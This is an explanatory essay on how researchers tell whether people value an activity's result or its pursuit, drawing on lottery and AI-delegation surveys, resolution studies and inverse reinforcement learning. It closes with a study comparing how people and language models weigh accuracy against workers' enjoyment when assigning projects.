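In yearly counts, the share of Americans who say they would keep working after winning the lottery has gone up and down. It was 65% in 1974, 77% in 1980, 72% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. Commentators often describe a long decline. The blog post *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011) gives a figure of about 80% for 1955. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*, the psychologist Scott Highhouse says that the share fell from 73% in 1980–93 to 68% in 1994–2006, and that nobody knows why. Some people think Americans have become less religious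 about work, and others think they have become more honest. The 2021 records are also the first with a category for people who skipped the question on the web, and people may find it easier to tell a web survey than an interviewer that they would rather not work.

The answers also depend on what people are asked. In August 2013, Gallup asked American workers whether they would keep working if they won $10 million, and two-thirds said they would. But when the question was about staying in their current job, nearly two-thirds of workers who were enthusiastic about their jobs said they would stay, compared with fewer than half of the rest, according to Gallup's *"Engaged" Workers Would Keep Jobs Upon Winning Lottery*. Some of those who would keep working would apparently do so in a different job. Answers also vary by country. About 90% of Israeli workers in two representative samples said they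 would continue working, according to an abstract on the website For Work / Against Work.

In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed people who had won lotteries in Ohio and Iowa between 1985 and 1999. Of the 117 winners in the final sample, 100 had kept working in some form and 17 had stopped. Most had stayed full time with the same employer, including a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million.

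The share of lottery winners who kept working, 85%, is well above the share of Americans who say they would, but the two figures aren't comparable. The prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million, and $23,000 isn't enough to retire on at 43, the winners' average age. Those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million among those who stopped. Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and people who have stopped working may be less inclined to answer questions about work.

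Arvey and his colleagues also asked the winners how important work was in their lives, for example whether they agreed that life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work. Winners who agreed more with such statements were less likely to have quit, especially if they had won a lot, so the answers seem to measure something real, though not very well. The size of the prize accounted for 15% of the variation in who quit, and the importance of work for a further 5%, or 9% if one includes the way it mattered more after big wins.

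Some lottery winners also answered as much as 12 years after they won. A man who quit his job in 1990 may since have decided that work never mattered much to him. Arvey and colleagues found that people who had won more did not rate work as less important, which suggests that money alone doesn't change people's answers, though quitting still might.

Tax records avoid the problem of who chooses to reply to a survey. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used administrative data on American lottery winners and found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. If few winners quit, as Arvey's survey suggests, many of the others must be working less or taking jobs that pay less. So someone who truthfully says she would keep working after a win may still want to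 work much less.

The lottery question has a more basic limitation, which is that it asks a worker to imagine having only one result of her job, the pay, without doing the work. A nurse who says she would stay wants something besides money, but it could be her patients' recovery, her colleagues' company or the nursing itself. If she cares only about her patients' recovery, she would welcome a machine that could treat them equally well, so a survey would have to ask her about such a machine to find out.

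### Scales for effort and manual work

Psychologists have also tried to measure how much people value effort in general. Aidan Campbell, Joanne Chung and Michael Inzlicht developed a scale for the *meaningfulness of effort*, on which people rate, for instance, how much pushing themselves makes an activity feel important. People who score higher tend to be more satisfied with their jobs and lives.

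A narrower scale measures how much meaning people find in manual labour. De Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023), in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, found that people who find more meaning in it are less inclined to adopt products such as robot vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum is closer to the nurse's machine, since it supplies a clean floor and removes the cleaning.

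General scales like these can help predict how a large group will behave, but they are a poor guide to any one activity. Someone who finds effort meaningful may feel that way about gardening but not about sweeping floors. Strivers and achievers could also agree that pushing themselves makes things feel important, even though they would disagree about whether a failed attempt was worth making.

Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied activities that people treat as part of who they are, such as cooking, cycling and fishing. In six studies, people who identified strongly with an activity resisted automated features that would make it harder to credit the result to themselves. A keen angler may be happy with a better rod but dislike a device that catches the fish. This angler resembles the achiever, who wants the fish and also wants to be the one who caught it. The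 same preference would also fit an angler who mainly wants a reputation for fishing well.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Researchers can use surveys about AI to put the question about the nurse's machine to people in almost any job. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer, such as analysing a loan applicant's finances. Workers imagined an AI system that could do a task for them completely, and rated how much they would want it to, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

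The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. But an average of 3 could come from ten people who would each like some help, or from five who want to be rid of the task and five who would hate to lose it. The averages alone are therefore not enough to distinguish these people, which is the aim here.

Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more also chose reasons from a list. They chose freeing up time for high-value work in 69% of these cases and the task being repetitive in 47%. The first reason suggests that many of them wanted to drop one pursuit to make room for another. But a conscientious employee would also be expected to give that reason, and people choosing from a list may pick the most respectable reason rather than their real one.

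Artists and designers were much less keen. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3, according to the Stanford SALT Lab's summary of the study. They may love the work, but they may also think AI does it badly or fear for their income. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced some worry. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to do the work properly, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% (fewer than one in twenty of all workers asked) said AI lacked human qualities, a category that included losing creative control. The workers were answering in their own words, though, and more might have agreed with this last concern if asked about it directly.

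In one of the study's better-known results, workers in 45% of occupations most often favoured an equal partnership with AI. They were rating how much collaboration the task would need to go well, so the result doesn't show that they wanted to keep hold of the work. For example, a bookkeeper might believe that an AI would need her help but wish that it didn't.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to everyday life. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine tasks from a list of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all (4), and how much they worried that life would lose some of its excitement or fulfilment if an AI could do the whole task.

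Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Creative work was also fairly low, at 1.93. People who worried more about fulfilment wanted slightly less automation. After controlling for trust, expected savings and other factors, Wheeler and her colleagues found that each extra point of worry was associated with 0.077 points less automation. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" is four points, so it would lower the answer by about 0.3. A four-point increase in trust in the AI would raise it by about 1.9.

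If we know only that someone turned an AI down, distrust is a more likely reason than love of the task. Some people who refused to let an AI bargain for them said they distrusted it. Researchers could reduce the effect of distrust by asking people to imagine that the AI would do the work exactly as well as they would, though some people would find that hard to do.

The question about fulfilment may also miss people who value a pursuit. A keen cook might not worry about an AI that could cook, since nobody would stop her from cooking. Someone else might worry that his life will be emptier for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as having too much free time. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who had done a task before how they felt about doing it, but left those answers out of their main analysis, so it isn't clear whether enjoyment would have predicted more than worry did.

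They also asked how much the results of each task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity, and found that this made no detectable difference to how much automation people wanted. This need not conflict with what Leung and his colleagues found about cooks and anglers, because how much a result affects someone is a separate question from whether it matters who produces it. For example, a medical diagnosis can greatly affect a patient's well-being, but few patients want to make it themselves.

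People wanted slightly more automation of learning (2.26) than of household tasks (2.09), and fewer than 10% wanted none, the lowest share for any area. This is strange, because a machine can't learn Spanish for someone. One respondent explained that they wanted an AI to adapt to their level and track their progress, as a good teacher would. Although the question was about an AI that could do the task completely, many people evidently answered as if it were about an AI that would help them. Their written descriptions of how they would like an AI to take part support this. Two-thirds of the usable answers involved assistance or advice, just under half involved the AI doing the task itself, and a quarter involved both. A high score in this survey therefore doesn't show that someone would accept the result without pursuing it.

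### Whether AI is aimed at the work people like

If workers would mostly like to hand over dull tasks, it matters which tasks AI can do. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks they knew well on 33 questions about meaning, such as whether a task needed new ideas, made them happy, left them free to decide how to do it, or existed only to satisfy bureaucracy. To cover far more tasks, they then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 10,131 of them while playing the part of a worker. They used patents to identify tasks that AI seems likely to affect, and compared these with tasks that it doesn't seem likely to affect.

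Tasks that machines are likely to affect scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Tasks they are less likely to affect scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, and building relationships. This runs against the common hope that machines will do the tedious work and leave people the interesting parts.

The differences were modest, however. Ranjit and her colleagues counted a difference if it was statistically reliable and at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from a worker's by 1.1 points. Workers differed from one another by almost as much, and random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a bias shared across the ratings would remain. If GPT-4o rates programming and design as creative and happy work because people write about them that way, the comparison will reflect that bias. When the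 researchers used only workers' ratings, six of the seven differences held up, but the difference in creativity did not.

The more reliable finding is that AI may affect work that people enjoy and control. They wouldn't necessarily lose that work, since "affected" included tasks that AI could only speed up. Ranjit and colleagues also didn't ask whether workers would mind. An architect who enjoys drawing up a first layout may still be happy to have AI do it if that gives her more time with the client.

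### When a result still feels like one's own

Surveys can ask people who have already worked with AI about real experiences instead of imagined ones. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe two things they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Only 52 people finished the survey. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and social media, and most were well-educated heavy users of AI, so the percentages mean little, but the descriptions are more useful.

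People tended to feel that the work was theirs when they had led it, made the decisions or rewritten what the AI produced. Approving the AI's suggestions wasn't enough. One person said of a task that didn't feel like theirs, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Others disowned emails that didn't sound like them, or code they couldn't understand. A few felt more ownership after the AI had done badly, because seeing what they disliked helped them work out what they wanted.

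Surprisingly, 42% of people said they could definitely have managed without AI when the work felt like their own, compared with 63% when it didn't. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw. With AI they could finally see the pictures they had imagined, which one described as honouring their younger self.

These writers don't fit the climbers' formula, in which a pursuit is either done or not done, because they did the imagining and choosing but not the drawing. If they valued telling a story in pictures, AI gave them the outcome and also more of the pursuit than they had before. An illustrator who loves drawing would describe the same software very differently. A survey about "making a picture book" would put the writers and the illustrator in the same category, so researchers need to ask which part of an activity someone cares about.

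Feeling that a result is one's own is also different from valuing the pursuit of it. People often felt no ownership of routine emails and formatting, which they could easily have done themselves but hadn't wanted to do. They seem not to have missed that feeling. Asking people whether a result feels like their own is therefore useful only if they are also asked whether they wanted it to.

### New Year's resolutions

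All these surveys rely on what people say, and few compare it with what the same people later do. One exception is a study of New Year's resolutions by Woolley et al., who recruited 2,000 Americans around the New Year and asked about the main resolution each had made. Three questions were about whether the resolution was important, useful and likely to change their life, and three were about whether pursuing it was enjoyable, engaging and a positive experience. The researchers then asked them about every four months how well they were sticking to it. By November, 577 were still replying.

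On a seven-point scale, people rated their resolutions an average of 6.27 for importance and 5.41 for enjoyment. In a separate survey, 90% said they would make a resolution because it mattered in the long run, rather than because it was enjoyable at the time. Yet enjoyment predicted who kept their resolutions, while importance did not. People who said at some point that they had achieved their resolution had rated it 5.73 for enjoyment in January, compared with 5.18 for everyone else. The two groups' ratings of importance were almost the same, at 6.23 and 6.18.

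Nearly everyone rated their resolution as important, so the importance ratings varied little and could predict little. But the pattern was the same among 267 people in China, many of whom had resolutions about work or study, and it held there after the researchers corrected for the narrower spread of the importance ratings.

They also looked at 439 Americans who wanted to walk more and whose phones had counted their steps. People whose enjoyment was one standard deviation above average had walked about 1,250 more steps a day. Step counts are firmer evidence about behaviour than people's own reports of how well they are doing, but this result is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour, because the steps were counted over the two weeks before people were asked about enjoyment. Someone who has just seen how much she walked may conclude that she likes walking. In the year-long study,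 at least, people who had stuck to their resolutions did not clearly come to enjoy them more.

People may still have been right about why they made their resolutions. They may have kept going because they enjoyed it but wanted mainly the result, like the runner who would rather have a pill. The reason they gave in January is a better guide to what they valued than their reason for continuing.

The questions also blur the distinction between valuing an outcome and valuing its pursuit. Woolley and her colleagues treat "important for you to do" as a sign of extrinsic motivation, which is about results. But a woman who has resolved to learn the cello may think that playing is important for its own sake, and would agree with that statement even if she never expected to play well. All three questions about intrinsic motivation concern how the pursuit feels, so the medical students who value learning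 anatomy without enjoying it would score low on them. The study measures enjoyment well, but uses it as a proxy for valuing the pursuit.

Questions modelled on the two tests would come closer to separating strivers from achievers. A researcher could ask the would-be cellist whether she would like to wake up tomorrow able to play, without having practised, and whether she would still practise if a teacher told her that she would never be any good. She might say no to the first and yes to the second, or yes to both. Shao's and Wheeler's questions resemble the first, but neither survey included a question like the second, which is the one that separates the two groups.

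Even then, her answers would be predictions, and people aren't especially good at predicting their own motivation. In another follow-up, Woolley and her colleagues described a goal of eating healthily and asked 400 people what would better predict whether someone stuck to it. They had to choose between something like enjoyment and something like importance in each of three pairs. On average they chose enjoyment 1.31 times, slightly below the 1.5 expected from random choice, although the year-long study suggests that it was the better answer each time. People predicting their own behaviour chose it 1.21 times, and those predicting someone else's chose it 1.42 times. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, people are slightly better at judging what will keep someone else going than what will keep them going themselves.

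## What an observer can infer from behaviour

If people predict their own motivation badly, an observer might do better to ignore what they say and watch what they do. But researchers have proved that watching a climber go up the same mountain every weekend, even for ten years, cannot settle whether she values the summit or the climb, though it would supply far more evidence than a questionnaire. The observer has to see what she does when the options change.

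### Working backwards from choices to rewards

The proofs come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a computer a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each step it can take. The computer then finds by trial and error which way of acting earns the highest total. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer instead supplies examples of somebody doing the task, and the computer looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did.

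*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers to 110 million Google Maps trips, to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A traveller who takes a longer road for the scenery evidently cares about more than arriving, but an observer can infer this only because a quicker road was available.

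Economists separately developed very similar mathematics, often to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of what Danes do when the tax is low, so economists estimated what car owners want and calculated how they would behave under other taxes. Predicting who will use a cable car before it is built is the same sort of problem.

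Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a programmer who only wants a robot to copy someone's behaviour needn't care whether the inferred rewards match that person's real motives. The match matters a great deal, however, to anyone who wants to understand the person.

### Two climbers on a one-way path

Suppose a path goes up a mountain in three steps, from the valley to a first camp, then to a second camp, then to the summit. Climbers can't turn back, so their only decision is whether to set off. Staying at home is worth 0, and the effort of each step is worth −1.

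Two women can each climb a mountain in three steps, and the effort of each step takes 1 off its value. Climber A is a sightseer who gets 9 at the summit and nothing before it, so her steps are worth −1, −1 and 8. Climber B is a striver who gets 3 for each step, so each of hers is worth 2. Both climbs total 6, which is better than staying at home, so both women climb every time.

Then a company builds a cable car, which takes no effort to ride. Walking gives each of them 6, but riding gives A 9 and B 0, so A rides and B walks. Suppose instead that the authorities close the last step, and walkers come down from the second camp by a side track. Setting off would now give A −2 and B 4, so A stays at home and B still climbs.

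### Moving the value along the path

There is a general recipe for producing pairs like A and B. Take any reward function *r* that fits someone's behaviour, choose a number Φ(*s*) for each place *s*, and change the reward for going from *s* to the next place *s′* as follows:

*r′* = *r* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

This is *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential, which has to be 0 wherever the activity ends. γ is the discount factor, which measures how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference. In most of the theorems below γ is less than 1, but setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

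Let γ = 1, and let Φ be 0 in the valley, 3 at the first camp, 6 at the second camp and 0 at the summit. A's rewards then change as follows:

- valley to first camp: −1 + 3 − 0 = 2
- first camp to second camp: −1 + 6 − 3 = 2
- second camp to summit: 8 + 0 − 6 = 2

A's rewards on the path are now the same as B's. The formula adds reward as A gets closer to the summit and subtracts it when she arrives. The 3 and the 6 are each added once and subtracted once, so the total is still 6.

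The same cancelling happens on every route between the same two places, so a mountain with many paths would not solve the problem. An observer who watches a traveller choose a coast road over a motorway can learn that she prefers the coast road, but not whether she enjoys each view as she passes it or is simply pleased, on arriving, to have come that way. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this uncertainty remains "regardless of how rich the data is". It also doesn't come from dividing the climb into three steps, since *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results about identifying rewards to much more general sets of places and actions.

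An observer who wants a single answer has to make an assumption, and some common assumptions settle in advance whether people value the pursuit. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward always fits the person's behaviour perfectly, and it implies that people do everything for the immediate reward of doing it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that many standard methods tacitly assume that a person considers only the next reward. Anyone who applied such a method to A would have to conclude that she likes the first step better than staying at home.

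In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant that infers a person's goal from her actions and instructions, then helps her reach it at the lowest expected cost. They define a goal as a set of end states, so when the person in one test problem wants a coloured gem behind locked doors, opening the doors is only a cost. They mention that the assistant could also be uncertain about the costs, which would allow for someone who likes opening doors. Without that addition, the assistant would treat such a person as if she only wanted to get the gem quickly.

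### Options that were never available

Potential shaping accounts for only part of the difference between A and B. The cable car runs from the valley to the summit, and Φ is 0 at both ends, so shaping leaves the ride worth 9 to A, whereas it is worth 0 to B. An observer of the old path couldn't have known either value, because nobody could ride and so nobody's behaviour depended on what a ride was worth.

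A third climber helps to separate the two problems. C, an achiever, gets 9 at the summit, but only if she climbed there.

| Climber | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole climb | Cable car | Last step closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 8 | 6 | 9 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

A and C have identical rewards on the path and differ only in their reward for a ride that neither could take. B and C differ only in how the value is spread over the climb. Closing the summit reveals this difference because the trip now ends at the second camp, where Φ is 6, and the differences in reward between B and C cancel only if Φ is 0 at the end.

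In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what several kinds of evidence cannot show about a person's rewards, even when there is an unlimited amount of it. One kind is the behaviour of a person who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Her behaviour cannot distinguish between sets of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or only in the rewards for moves she never had the chance to make. Where chance decides the result of an action, it also reveals only the average reward. Someone who never slips reveals even less, because her choices show which option was better but not by how much.

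Asking people to rate complete trips wouldn't distinguish A from B either, because both would accurately rate a complete climb 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that neither exact ratings of complete trips nor comparisons between them can rule out potential shaping. Comparisons between parts of trips are much more informative. Given a choice between only the first two steps and only the last one, A prefers the last (8 against −2) and B prefers the first two (4 against 2). With enough comparisons of this kind, and occasional mistakes that indicate how strong each preference is, an observer could work out the reward for every possible step. The observer still couldn't tell A from C, because comparisons of possible steps don't include the cable car.

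None of this matters to a guide who only wants to take A and B up the old path, since the same advice suits both. It matters when someone uses what they learned there to make decisions about a changed mountain. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards can depend on where a step leads, the old evidence may put almost no limit on what a step is worth wherever the new setting works differently.

### Climbers who can turn back

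Most real climbers can turn back, so an observer can also watch who does. Suppose turning back is worth 0. At the second camp, A has 8 to gain by going on, while B has only 2 because she has already had two-thirds of what she came for. If neither ever makes a mistake in choosing, both go on. But in the usual model of such mistakes, with the amount of randomness set at 1, B turns back about one time in eight and A about one time in 3,000. Giving up close to the top can therefore be a sign that someone values the climb itself, although most people would probably think it shows she doesn't care much about climbing.

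Another sort of climber would behave exactly as A does. If we apply the shaping formula to turning back as well as to the three steps, turning back becomes worth −3 at the first camp and −6 at the second. A climber with these values enjoys every step as much as B does but hates giving up, and hates it more the higher she gets. She would ride the cable car, since that gives her 9 and climbing gives her 6. She would also stay at home when the summit is closed, because two steps and a retreat from the second camp come to 2 + 2 − 6 = −2.

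Neither test can separate her from A, and no other change to the mountain could either, because potential shaping preserves a person's best choices in every setting if it covers every move she could make. One might therefore doubt that the two women really differ. A difference would show if they compared parts of a climb, but they could only imagine that choice, because nobody can take just the first two steps without then going on or coming down.

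Economists usually deal with this by assuming a value for one action in every situation, for example that turning back is always worth 0. They can then calculate the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model will still fit everything the person has done so far, but its predictions about a new situation may fail.

### When a second setting is enough

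Cao and colleagues explain the problem by counting. Suppose there are four places and two possible actions in each, which makes eight unknown rewards. In each place, the observer sees how often the person takes one action, which also tells her how often they take the other. That gives her only four numbers, so one number per place remains free. This free number is the value of being in that place, including everything that might happen afterwards. Whatever values she chooses, some set of rewards will fit the behaviour.

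A second setting provides four more numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings differ enough, the observer can then work out all the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, which never affects a choice. The settings can differ in where actions lead or in how much people discount the future.

An observer who saw A and B both when they were patient and when they were impatient could tell them apart without a cable car or a barrier. If they are so impatient that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.4, A's climb is worth −1 − 0.4 + (8 × 0.16) = −0.12, so she stays at home. B's climb is worth 2 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 3.12, so she climbs.

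The theorem holds only if the rewards are the same in both settings and the person makes mistakes in the way the model assumes. If the settings are too similar, small errors in measuring how often she does something lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. An observer can also learn more from some settings than from others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids made of the same kinds of square in different layouts. A learner can rule out fewer reward functions in one grid than in the other, so what it learns there may fail in the other grid.

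Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. To show how this helps, they describe a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest route to a square marked *x*, and chooses one that passes through a square *y*. The agent may like *y*, or *y* may just be on the way. By moving the walls, the observer learns that the agent will settle for *y* if *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven.

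Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. She offers choices between pairs of places and keeps the winners until she has found the best place, then finds the worst in the same way. For every other place, she offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst, and adjusts the odds until the two options are about equally attractive. She can test many places at once, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so about twenty experiments would be enough to value 100 places to within a hundredth of the full range.

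An experimenter who can only move walls has a harder job, but still learns much more by using varied mazes. In simulations with 100 squares, the best of them worth 10, the most successful method using a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average. Amin and Singh did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

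The method has trouble with people like C because it attaches rewards to places regardless of how someone got there. One could count "on the summit after climbing" and "on the summit after riding" as two different places, much as Sen's comprehensive outcomes do. But then the experimenter could no longer send people anywhere she likes, because she cannot move someone straight from her kitchen to having climbed a mountain. The result shows how much a few well-chosen tests can reveal, but nobody could carry out the whole procedure with a goal of this sort.

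All these results also depend on having the right account of how people choose. Skalse and Abate think that observers will never have one, except perhaps in very narrow areas. Most models assume that people discount the future at a steady rate and don't mind risk, but psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. For example, a woman who plans a climb every Friday but stays in bed every Saturday may still value climbing and have trouble getting up.

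Beliefs also complicate the inference, because A might walk to the barrier if she thought it would open. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred beliefs instead. The researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are playing, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. That assumption is safe even if some players are strivers in Nguyen's sense, since strivers also want to win while they are playing.

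### When people take the movement as the goal

People routinely guess one another's goals without this mathematics. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed 128 American adults a cartoon character who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again, and slid to the other side and back. For 26 of the viewers, the screen also showed coloured balls and boxes, and the movements put each ball into the box of the same colour. All 26 said that the character meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in empty space. Of these, 50 said that his goal was simply to make those movements, and 33 supposed that he was after something else, such as an object above him that they couldn't see.

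The viewers' predictions matched their explanations. Of the 43 who thought the movements were the goal, 36 expected Tim to continue the pattern. Of the 26 who saw the same empty screen but assumed there was some outside goal, only 15 did, about what guessing would produce.

Two more experiments helped explain why viewers took movement itself to be the goal. When a machine pushed Tim along the same route while he slept, none of 30 viewers took the movements as his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself. In the last experiment, Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it, and none of 30 viewers thought he was hopping for its own sake. When he hopped towards the box and away again, between 33% and 43% thought so, and extra trips back and forth made no clear difference. People seem to conclude that someone is moving for its own sake when the movement is deliberate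 but would be an inefficient way to achieve anything else.

Schachner and Carey think this is sensible reasoning about probabilities. Any movement could be somebody's goal, so each particular movement is unlikely. A goal such as sorting the balls predicts much more exactly what Tim will do, so when he does it, his action is stronger evidence for that goal.

An observer who reasoned like this would watch A and B on the old path and conclude that both wanted the summit, which is true only of A. She would notice what B cared about only if B did something wasteful, such as walking past the cable car. People who efficiently pursue an activity they value are therefore easy to mistake for people who want to get it over with.

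An observer can also make the opposite mistake, because someone who takes a roundabout route may be lost. Tim's case is also simpler than B's, since there was nothing on the empty screen for him to pursue. Schachner and Carey expect, but didn't test, that if someone opened a box in a needlessly elaborate way, people would think she had two goals, to make those movements and to open the box. Having both goals would be closer to how a climber who refuses the cable car thinks of the summit.

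### What it costs to find out

Rawat and Rust describe being able to experiment on people as a "luxury", and Amin and Singh note that observing someone may be expensive. Experiments can also leave the person being observed worse off. If the authorities close the last step for a day to learn what A and B value, A loses the 6 she would have had from climbing, and B gets 4 instead of 6. Putting a cable car beside the path leaves neither of them worse off in this example, and A gains 3. It therefore makes sense to start with offers and to block results only when an offer leaves an important difference unresolved, such as the one between B and C. An observer could sometimes avoid causing the loss herself by waiting for a storm to close the summit, but she would have to allow for the storm also making the climb less pleasant.

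A test can still be worthwhile before an irreversible decision. Suppose a company wants to replace the path with a cable car for a single climber, who is equally likely to be A or B. A would gain 3 a day and B would lose 6, an average loss of 1.5, so the company shouldn't replace the path without knowing which climber she is. Closing the summit for one day would show this, at an average loss of 4. If the company then replaced the path only for A, the average gain of 1.5 a day would make up for that loss within three days. But if the company can keep the path open beside the cable car, A gains her 3 and B keeps her 6 without a test.

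The theorems also assume that a person wants the same things in every setting, but an offer can change what she wants, as it may have done with the charity runners. A climber may also act differently if she knows why someone is watching. If A's friends love the path and she hears that the company will keep it only if people walk, she may not take the cable car until the observer has left.

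## How AI systems weigh enjoyment and when they leave work to people

Even after an observer has worked out that a climber loves the walk, someone has to decide how much the climber's enjoyment should count against a faster or safer way up. Managers face a similar decision when a machine does a job better than an employee who enjoys it. Herbert Simon asked in 1973 whether organisations should give up some efficiency to make work more rewarding. Companies may now leave some of these decisions to AI systems.

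### Managers who know what the worker enjoys

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) put Simon's question to 800 Americans in two preregistered experiments. Participants imagined they were managers and assigned a series of special projects, each to either an employee or an AI system. An employee who got a project would do it instead of her usual work.

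For each project, participants saw the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's, and a score from −100 to 100 for how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than her usual work. Collins and colleagues combined 15 accuracy differences, from −35 to 35, with 21 levels of enjoyment to make 315 projects. They told participants that the accuracy figures already included any extra effort that enjoyment might bring, so they had no reason to favour a happy worker just because she would try harder.

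They then fitted a logistic model to the choices:

chance of choosing the employee = σ(*k* + *m* × accuracy difference + *n* × enjoyment)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100% and large negative numbers become nearly 0%. The constant *k* allows for a general leaning towards people or machines. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, *m* was about 0.09 and *n* about 0.03. If a manager would otherwise be undecided, a 10-point lead in accuracy adds 0.9 inside the brackets, which raises the employee's chance of getting the project from 50% to 71%.

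Dividing *m* by *n* gives an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy, which came to 3.46 before rounding. So if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the employee had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than her usual work to make up for it. People gave more weight to sparing an employee something unpleasant than to giving her something pleasant. The rate was 3.01 for projects she would enjoy less than her usual work and 4.05 for projects she would enjoy more.

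In the second experiment, 600 other people also saw whether each project was of low, medium or high importance to the organisation. The exchange rate was 2.96 at low stakes, 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate and the employee would enjoy the project 50 points more than her usual work. Leaving aside any general leaning, people would typically choose the employee at low and medium stakes, where about 30 and 40 points of enjoyment are enough to offset the AI's accuracy advantage. At high stakes they would typically choose the AI, because the employee would need to enjoy the project about 61 points more.

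These rates pool everyone's choices, so they may not describe any particular manager. Some participants may have looked only at accuracy while others cared a great deal about enjoyment. With only two main numbers on the screen, people may also have felt they should use both, and they lost nothing by being kind to an imaginary employee. Participants knew only the difference between the two workers' accuracy, so a gap of 10 points could mean 99 against 89, where the less accurate worker fails far more often, or 50 against 40, where neither is reliable. Real managers would probably treat those cases differently.

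### Language models as managers

Collins and colleagues gave the same projects to 21 language models, with nearly the same instructions, and sampled 40 answers to each. When the researchers didn't mention stakes, most models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but the amounts varied widely, even among models from the same company. Thirteen models had exchange rates reliably different from people's. For eight of the 13, it took more enjoyment to offset a point of accuracy than it did for people, from about 4 points to about 25. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker. Grok 4.20 mostly chose the employee only when she was more accurate and would also enjoy the project, so it sometimes spared employees work they would have done better but not enjoyed.

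All 21 models gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 of them shifted more than people did. Between low and high stakes, the exchange rate, in points of enjoyment per point of accuracy, rose by 3.2 for people and by a median of 18.1 for the models. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Eleven models had high-stakes rates above 20. Since enjoyment could not exceed 100 and the smallest gap in accuracy was 5 points, no amount of enjoyment could be expected to change those models' decisions. Five models never let enjoyment override accuracy at high stakes.

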